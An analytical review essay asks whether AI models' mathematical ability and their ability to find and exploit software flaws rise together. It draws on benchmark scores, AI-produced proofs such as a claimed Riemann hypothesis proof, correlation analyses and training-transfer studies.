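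Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws that was hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many flaws companies reported. At 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code, and a search on that scale with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

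The maintainers of curl had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one more low-severity flaw and reported four that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This result suggests the earlier tools were good, but it is a poor test of whether Mythos Preview is better, because those tools may have left few flaws to find.

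Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview is clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. The model seems to raise fewer false alarms, partly because it can confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Fewer false alarms save maintainers time, even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors.

### Newer models

Anthropic's later models have kept improving on its own tests. In CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, a model must carry out a complete attack in several stages, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed. CVE Rediscovery tests whether a model can rediscover known flaws. The figures for the first three models below come from Epoch AI's June review, and the rest come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

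| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | – |

Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Cyber under OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to a note to the table, each laboratory's CyScenarioBench score is based on its own set of tasks, so the table can't show that Mythos 5.2 beats GPT-6 Cyber. If Anthropic's tasks changed between June and the later tests, that change could also explain part of the rise.

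Anthropic singles out the Mythos models for security work, yet Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on both tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 had reported that the model substantially outperformed the earlier Opus 5 on almost every security test, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

For a few years, competitions were the usual test of models' mathematical ability, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Competition problems have known answers, but open problems, like zero-days, have no published solution for a model to reproduce.

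A model that proves a new result may still have taken part of the solution from earlier work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results by an internal version of Astra before the model's release, ranging from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten at about $2,000, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Lean can't settle such a complaint, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not where the ideas came from. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI was still presenting the results as solutions or "substantial progress", according to Axios' *AI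 is changing math* (2026).

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model that the public can't use. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the collection four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The manuscripts cover 372 problems, roughly 9% of the about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The average result took about three hours' worth of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, the kind of answer that most resembles a software flaw. Most of the others are general proofs.

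For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof. But nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The risk of a mismatch varies by result. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Every zero that matters here is a complex number with a real part between 0 and 1. The model proved that none of these real parts is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only thin, narrowing regions at the edges of the range. A mistake in the formal statement is unlikely because it is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Somebody outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*,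 that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, less than a day after releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The 17 manuscripts are only about 2% of the total, and Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. But few people could have read much of the collection by then, so the early count is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

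Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about the release did not endorse the results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

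### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always continues to do so. The alternative is a blowup, in which the equations give an infinite speed after a finite time. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can occur, with a version in Lean. About 10,000 agents worked on it. The fluid in the proof starts at rest and is pushed by an outside force, which the official wording of the problem allows. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Institute said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled", but promised an unhurried review. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

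In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found they didn't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked the proof in the code but not the one in the paper.

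Whether a blowup could occur without an outside force remained an open question. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have answered it in a 79-page paper produced with AI. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that a crucial step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the claim.

OpenAI had announced progress on another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind much of particle physics. The first half of the problem is to show that the theory rests on sound mathematics. On 10 November five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted its model's proof of this. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. They also admitted that they did not fully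 understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The second half, known as the mass gap, is still unsolved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, that all the zeros in question have a real part of exactly 1/2, is a much stronger statement about the zeta function than the October result. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude over about six weeks. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

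The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day later. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, so the organisations didn't have to worry about a badly translated statement. Volunteers then ran the proof through several checkers besides Lean's own kernel, in case one of them had a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

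The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's files also contain a more general version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked that version and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

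This result has had the most thorough independent checking of any here, but the Clay Institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Acceptance may take a while because nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet.

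Lean also can't show how much of the proof was Claude's work. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The model he used is not public, so other mathematicians can't yet test how far it would get without him.

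## Do the two abilities rise and fall together across models?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, and mathematics and security are unlikely to be exceptions. There is little evidence, and it is mostly indirect, on whether a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its general level is also unusually good at security, because the main studies compare scores with general ability, not mathematics with security.

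### One general factor

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. (Epoch AI swaps the last two figures in one place, apparently by mistake.) A test from a different field therefore predicts a model's rank almost as well as a test from the same field.

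Researchers often summarise such correlations with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of k benchmarks has a correlation of r, this first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard. The formula gives 9.69/12, or about 81%, for those values, and the first component accounted for 79.4%. The "general factor" is therefore another way of describing the high correlations, not extra evidence that a single ability produces them.

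Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a different set of benchmarks, with many missing scores, and the first component captured only about half of the variance. Mathematics and coding contributed about equally to that component. Its weights included 0.28 for a mock mathematics competition, 0.25 for the main part of FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems) and 0.23 for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

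The second component, which barely stood out from noise, separated models that were good at working as agents from models that were good at vision and at FrontierMath's hardest tier. Claude models were at the agent end and GPT-5 was at the other, hence the name "Claudiness". Finding flaws in real software takes a lot of agent work, so a model could likewise be relatively strong at security and weak at mathematics. The pattern may be fading, though. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) still found it across the Claude family, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level in mathematics, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150.

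Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may govern tasks that look unrelated, so that improving it improves performance on all of them. Or there may be many separate abilities, which companies pay to improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but only in the second case could a laboratory leave out the ability to find software flaws by no longer funding it. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

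Zhu tried to remove the effect of time, the most obvious common cause, by subtracting the score that each model's release date predicted on each benchmark and analysing what remained. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 model configurations, the 95% interval for this change ran from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7, so the data can't show how much of the general factor is due to release date. None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks tests security.

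### Predicting security scores from general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which is larger when the benchmark's tasks are close together in difficulty. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

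A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model should score 88% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 98% when it is two units above.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, R² averaged 0.81 (1 would be perfect prediction), which is remarkably good for a formula that uses one number per model. Still, there were exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

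The good fit doesn't extend to security. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index uses almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 of them and refit its statistical model to build a separate security index. The mathematics index uses only benchmarks already in the general index, so the two are bound to agree to some extent.

Shanghai AI Laboratory regularly tests models from many companies for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison and reports "a strong correlation" between general reasoning and success on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The summary gives no coefficient, and the report covers only 13 models, so two or three of them could strongly affect the result. The relationship also had a limit, since models solved easy and medium tasks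 quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Agents tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from errors.

An earlier edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), noted that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyber offence. This would happen if security skill rises with general ability, but also if both merely rise with time.

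Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide another rough comparison. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general ability. In security, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites estimates that the open model GLM 5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out four to seven months before it. The lags are similar, so open models don't seem to lack anything specific to security. But the security estimates cover only one open model, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol have since moved well above the earlier trend in security.

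### Holding general ability fixed

Partial correlation is the standard way to ask whether two abilities are linked beyond what a third one explains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematics and security scores correlate at 0.80, mathematics and general ability at 0.90, and security and general ability at 0.85. If general ability were the only link, mathematics and security should correlate at 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. The actual figure is only 0.035 higher. To get the partial correlation, divide this surplus by a measure of the variation that general ability leaves unexplained:

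(0.80 − 0.765) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15

A more intuitive way to get the same number is to predict each model's mathematics and security scores from its general ability, then correlate the two sets of prediction errors (actual score minus predicted score). A result of 0.15 means that a model that does better at mathematics than its general ability predicts is only slightly more likely to do better than predicted at security. The original correlation of 0.80 corresponds to 64% shared variance, and 0.15 to about 2%.

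The partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in the correlation between mathematics and security. It would be 0.37 if that correlation were 0.85 instead of 0.80, and −0.07 if it were 0.75. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, since with 20 models the 95% interval around 0.15 would run from about −0.32 to 0.57. Even this interval assumes the models are independent, although companies often build several from the same base.

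If the measure of general ability is noisy, controlling for it removes only part of general ability's effect on both skills. The rest stays in the partial correlation and looks like a special link between mathematics and security.

Mathematical training might improve a model's general reasoning, which might then help it find software flaws. Holding general ability fixed would hide that effect, just as comparing only equally fit people would hide the benefit of cycling for climbing stairs. Even a partial correlation of zero therefore wouldn't show that mathematical training has no effect on security skill. For a laboratory worried about release, an indirect effect matters as much as a direct one.

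### Models that are better at one than the other

Comparing two models from the same period avoids most of the problem with time, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 seem well suited to this. According to Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest with six proof problems, while Opus 4.6 scored 47%. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, ran the test soon after the human contest and had three AI models grade the proofs, because models tend to grade their own work too generously.

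If the two abilities were closely tied, GPT-5.4 should also be far ahead in security. It did better than Opus 4.6 in ordinary review at Category Labs, but the evidence is a single reserve-balance flaw that GPT-5.4 found and Opus 4.6 missed.

The companies' own security scores are a poor substitute for a larger shared test, because the testing rules differ. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI runs each of its capture-the-flag tasks 16 times and reports the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts would score about 99% on this measure, since 1 − 0.7¹² is 0.986. Many other benchmarks count single attempts, which would give the same model a score of 30%. OpenAI also uses only 34 of the 40 environments in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, and gives the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw.

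The olympiad may also exaggerate the difference in mathematics. Opus 4.6's score on Epoch AI's mathematics index is close to what its general ability predicts, so it is not weak at mathematics in general, though it could be weak at writing complete olympiad proofs. Comparing these two models therefore doesn't yet show whether the two abilities rise and fall together.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, allows a cleaner comparison because it can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first. In the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 tests, reasoning doubled its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, from 30% to 60%. But on *DefenderBench* (2025), a set of security tasks for agents that includes simulated network intrusions, it scored slightly lower with reasoning (78.40) than without it (81.65).

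This is the best sign so far that the two abilities can diverge, because the underlying model is the same in both cases. But two different groups ran the tests, and the security tasks may have needed little deep reasoning. DefenderBench found that models could break into a network when the infection followed a predictable pattern, which is a very different problem from writing an exploit for a modern browser.

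Another pair of models from the Shanghai tests suggests that a model can be good at contest mathematics and nearly useless as an agent. The open model QwQ-32b scored 70% on the AIME but only 8.5% on GAIA, which tests whether a model can use tools to complete tasks with several steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without long reasoning scored 30% on the AIME and 56.4% on GAIA. A model that is a poor agent won't get far in breaking into someone else's network, even if its mathematics scores are high.

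Specialised provers would take this separation furthest. AlphaProof from Google DeepMind, the provers from DeepSeek and Aristotle from Harmonic all concentrate on formal mathematics. If one of them could also find software flaws, general improvement across all abilities would not easily explain it. The Shanghai laboratory tested none of them in either edition, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers mainly general-purpose models, so neither programme shows whether these provers have any security skill.

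A low score on an ordinary security test wouldn't settle the question anyway, because a system built to write Lean might fail if it can't operate a terminal, however well it reasons about code. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its general index, on which a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. A fairer test would state the safety of a piece of code as a Lean theorem and ask the prover to prove or refute it, though someone would first have to write the specification.

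### Is security improving at the same pace?

Epoch AI's separate indices can't show whether security is improving faster than mathematics, because the method scales each to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Time horizons are more useful for this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, at 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

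In November 2025 AISI estimated that the security time horizon was doubling every eight months (less than threefold growth a year). By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months (nearly sixfold a year). For the same period, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months (a little over sevenfold a year) from software tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

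The close match between 4.7 and 4.2 months fits with general progress driving both, and finding flaws is partly a software skill, but steady growth in both is weak evidence of a link. The starting point of AISI's series is stronger evidence, because it begins in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and those models improved greatly at mathematics. DefenderBench found no benefit from reasoning on its own tasks, so if reasoning drove the faster growth in security, the benefit must depend on the task or have come with later models.

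Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond AISI's security trend. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software series shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. Security ability may therefore have jumped further than software ability in general, but one extra model rarely moves a fitted trend much, and AISI isn't sure whether the jump is the start of a faster trend. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance* quotes AISI as thinking that Mythos Preview was probably a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding rather than "a breakthrough specific to one model". A second company's model also beat the trend, which supports this reading but doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from autonomy.

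### Ceilings, tools and budgets

AISI also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its real horizon could be far longer than the tasks can measure.

Near a benchmark's maximum score, gains in ability barely raise the score. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with a slope of 2, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model two units above it scores 98%. A third unit adds less than two points. Small differences in score near the maximum are mostly luck, so even two closely linked abilities can look unrelated if all the models in a comparison score that high. The maximum may also be below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce old flaws, are described too vaguely to be solved as intended.

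Scores near zero can also hide progress. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes hard private tasks on which success stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to about 60% by late autumn. The models may have been improving all along without being good enough to finish a task. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, but it tested different models with different scaffolds, so nobody can tell from these results how much each factor contributed.

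Scaffolds alone can make a big difference to a model's score. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts that a stronger scaffold would raise Beam's score on 50 of Irregular's capture-the-flag tasks. A company that invests in security tools but not proof tools, or the reverse, could therefore produce a gap between the two abilities that has little to do with the model.

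The amount of computing has a similar effect. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in the computing used per attempt brought a roughly equal gain in performance in simulated networks, with no sign of levelling off. For its time horizons, however, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, against up to 100 million in the simulated networks. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable with one another, but it understates what they can do, especially recent models, which make the best use of extra tokens.

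Two studies that name the same benchmark may not have used the same test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits eight security benchmarks, including SecBench. SecBench's creators reported 47,910 questions but released only 3,000, and the audit could use only the 661 that were multiple-choice and in English. Many security benchmarks test knowledge, such as which category a known flaw belongs to, so a model could do well on them without being able to find a new flaw.

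AISI points out that an agent stuck partway through a long attack on a simulated network may lack the security skill for the next step or may have lost track of its plan. Only the first would be a weakness in security itself, and neither the agent's score alone nor a correlation between mathematics and security scores shows which is the cause.

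## Does training on mathematics make a model better at security work?

The best evidence would come from changing a model's training and measuring the result. Researchers have published many such experiments that test programming, and mathematical training usually helps. But no published study appears to have trained a model only on mathematics or formal proof and then measured how well it finds or exploits software flaws, or to have tried the reverse. The argument that mathematics makes a model better at breaking into systems therefore relies on the gains in programming, and nobody has tested whether those gains carry over to security.

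### From mathematics to code

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train two existing small reasoning models on about 49,000 mathematics problems and no code. The models had 7 and 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers then tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The smaller model's score rose from 37.6% to 44.4%, and the larger one's from 53.1% to 58.9%. Their scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose by 14.6 and 17.2 points, so the models improved roughly a third to a half as much at programming as at mathematics. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the gains were only 3.5 and 3.0 points.

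A second round of training, on 8,520 programming problems, raised scores on the original set by another 7.4 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one. The larger model's programming score therefore rose more from training on mathematics than from training on programming. The order may explain some of this difference, because training on whichever subject comes first can produce the easy gains.

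Mathematical training helped with every type of programming problem, especially counting and combinatorics. The round of programming training then brought a significant further improvement on problems about strings and graphs, which depend more on careful implementation. Much security work is probably more like the string and graph problems.

"Mathematics" also has a narrow meaning here. Chen and colleagues removed all proof questions because their checker could only compare short answers. The other experiments on mathematical training described below also mostly reward correct final answers, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a laboratory trains a model to write proofs in Lean.

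### Learning from rewards or from examples

Whether the gain reaches programming seems to depend on how the model learns the mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning. The other two learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model practises reproducing solutions that a stronger model wrote. One of these imitated long chains of reasoning, and the other imitated short answers.

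| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Planning (ACPBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.0 | 29.7 | 10.7 | 69.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7 | 40.6 | 65.4 | 70.0 |
| Imitation, long reasoning | 52.0 | 21.9 | 68.6 | 42.3 |
| Imitation, short answers | 16.0 | 23.5 | 69.3 | 41.4 |

The first two trained copies scored almost the same on the AIME, but one gained 11 points in programming and the other lost 8. Chen and colleagues had pointed to a similar contrast with a model that learned mathematics by imitation and scored 19.3% on LiveCodeBench. But that was a separate model with its own training history, so Huan and colleagues' comparison is much better evidence.

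Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because the model learns from its own attempts. They used KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing has changed, to measure how much training changed the model's word probabilities. On the instruction-following test, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after training the model to imitate short answers.

They also compared more than 20 published models using a "transferability index", which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. For other reasoning tasks, it gives the short-answer imitator 741.5 and the reinforcement-learning copy 79.6, although the imitator got worse at programming. The imitator barely improved at mathematics, so the index divides by a small number, and a very large relative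 rise in planning, from a starting score of 10.7, dominates the average for the other tasks. The raw programming scores are a better guide.

Training a model on its own attempts may matter more than the reward. *Ask to Distill* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a stronger model guides it word by word. Training on either mathematics or code improved performance on the other, although the experiments don't isolate the reason. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained a small model to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on mathematics improved its choices in code, but practice on code did little for its choices in mathematics. One suggested reason is that unit tests are a noisier signal.

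### How far the gain reaches

Training in one subject helps much less with hard tasks in another than with easy ones. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 3,000 problems from a different subject, then repeated this with a 32-billion-parameter version. Training in other subjects readily raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but scores on the harder LiveCodeBench and AIME rose considerably less.

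One of the six subjects, called simulation, is especially relevant to security. The model has to predict what a short program will output, or work out which input led to a given output, without running the code. People do much the same when they read code to look for flaws. Training on other subjects, including mathematics, produced limited gains in simulation and almost none on its hardest tests, so the model needed practice on simulation itself.

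Cheng and colleagues think this is because the original model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and reinforcement learning in any subject helps it use that knowledge, while less familiar tasks need direct training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) supports this with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning in any of the subjects tested raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by about 20 points, but its scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly when it trained on them. It is not known whether exploit writing would improve with training in other subjects, as mathematics did, or mainly with direct training, as puzzles did.

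Training on harder mathematics can even make a model worse at simple programming. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model mostly on difficult mathematics problems instead of the full range, its score on the 2024 AIME was 21.7%, up from 15.8%. But its score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%, and its LiveCodeBench score stayed about the same. The HumanEval score dropped sharply partway through training, so this may have been instability in one small model and not a general effect of hard mathematics.

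A more basic problem is that the gains in code may not come from the mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared mathematical training with reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, where a second model scored the answers. The chat-trained models did nearly as well on mathematics and code as the mathematics-trained ones. Perhaps almost any reinforcement learning trains a small model to use abilities it already has, for instance by reasoning for longer or finishing its answers properly. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Huan and colleagues can rule this out, because they didn't train a copy of the model on something unrelated for the same length of time.

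Most of these experiments also used Alibaba's Qwen models or models derived from them. Cheng and colleagues note earlier findings that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, while other model families improve much less. The size of any transfer from mathematics to security could therefore be quite different in a model like Claude.

### From code to security

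Work on coding agents gives some reason to expect the transfer to extend to security work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points, after reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks in which it had to operate a computer to complete a job. Two of those benchmarks used scaffolds it had never used in training. On one benchmark of software projects that take hours, it went from completing 1 of 20 tasks to 5. That benchmark is small, and the study has only one training run, but the kind of persistence it describes would be useful for writing an exploit.

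Several groups have trained models directly on security. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to judge whether code contains a vulnerability and beat many much larger models. The same model did poorly without the specialised training, so that training must account for most of the gain. The model didn't need to reason for longer or make several attempts, unlike models working on mathematics and general coding, which suggests that this sort of detection depends less on extended reasoning than on recognising what a flaw looks like.

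*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports improvements in three sizes of Qwen3 after training on capture-the-flag contests. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) applies similar training to three model families, including one that other researchers had already tuned for software engineering. Neither project includes a model trained on mathematics alone.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a security model trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of security, instruction-following and mathematics tasks. The model improved most on security tasks that need extended analysis, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 33.1% to 43.3%. It is unclear whether the mathematics training helped with security, the security training helped with mathematics, or each helped only with its own subject. Only separate training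 runs could distinguish these possibilities.

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes an agent trained on contest problems about breaking ciphers, which are often mathematical puzzles. The agent also improved on picoCTF, a contest for school pupils, and on multiple-choice questions about cryptography. The improvement carried over from one kind of security task to another, and the training included some mathematics.

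*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) is perhaps the mathematical study closest to security work, because its model practises finding counterexamples to false theorems, much as a flaw finder looks for an input that breaks a program. The model scored 13% on MATH-500 before training, 55% after imitation and 65% after reinforcement learning. The starting score is very low for a model of this size, so part of the rise may come from learning to present answers properly, although the training included no examples in the test's answer format. The study tested the model only on mathematics, and an obvious next step would have been to test it on code with a known flaw.

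### Where did Mythos Preview's skill come from?

People argue from test scores and company disclosures because there are no controlled experiments on the largest models. In April, Carlini and colleagues set out Anthropic's position that skill at security work followed from general improvements, without explicit training.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubted this in a blog post soon after the announcement. He suspected that Mythos Preview was the first model to go through serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, but he called the idea highly speculative and said he had no inside information.

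Millidge first argues that attacks suit this kind of training almost perfectly. There is plenty of software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than carrying one out. Anthropic already had the machinery for training coding agents, and the security tests it had built for its safety assessments could easily become training tasks.

Millidge's second argument is that Mythos Preview's scores seem to fit a larger model with targeted training on top. A bigger model usually improves modestly at nearly everything, while reinforcement learning on a particular task produces a large improvement in that task. Mythos Preview improved enormously in security, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas.

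The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exploit fails if any one of its steps fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit has 20 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time. It will complete the exploit about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). If general improvement raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time. A broad, moderate gain can therefore look like a sudden leap in security ability, and the rise from 2 Firefox exploits to 181 might have happened this way. Real models can retry failed steps, which makes the effect less extreme.

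The two accounts may also be compatible. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" but doesn't list the tasks. If many of them involved repairing crashes and memory errors, the model would have practised a good part of flaw-finding, even if nobody labelled the tasks "security". Carlini and colleagues could then be right that they did not explicitly train for the skill, and Millidge could still be right that the model had practised something very similar.

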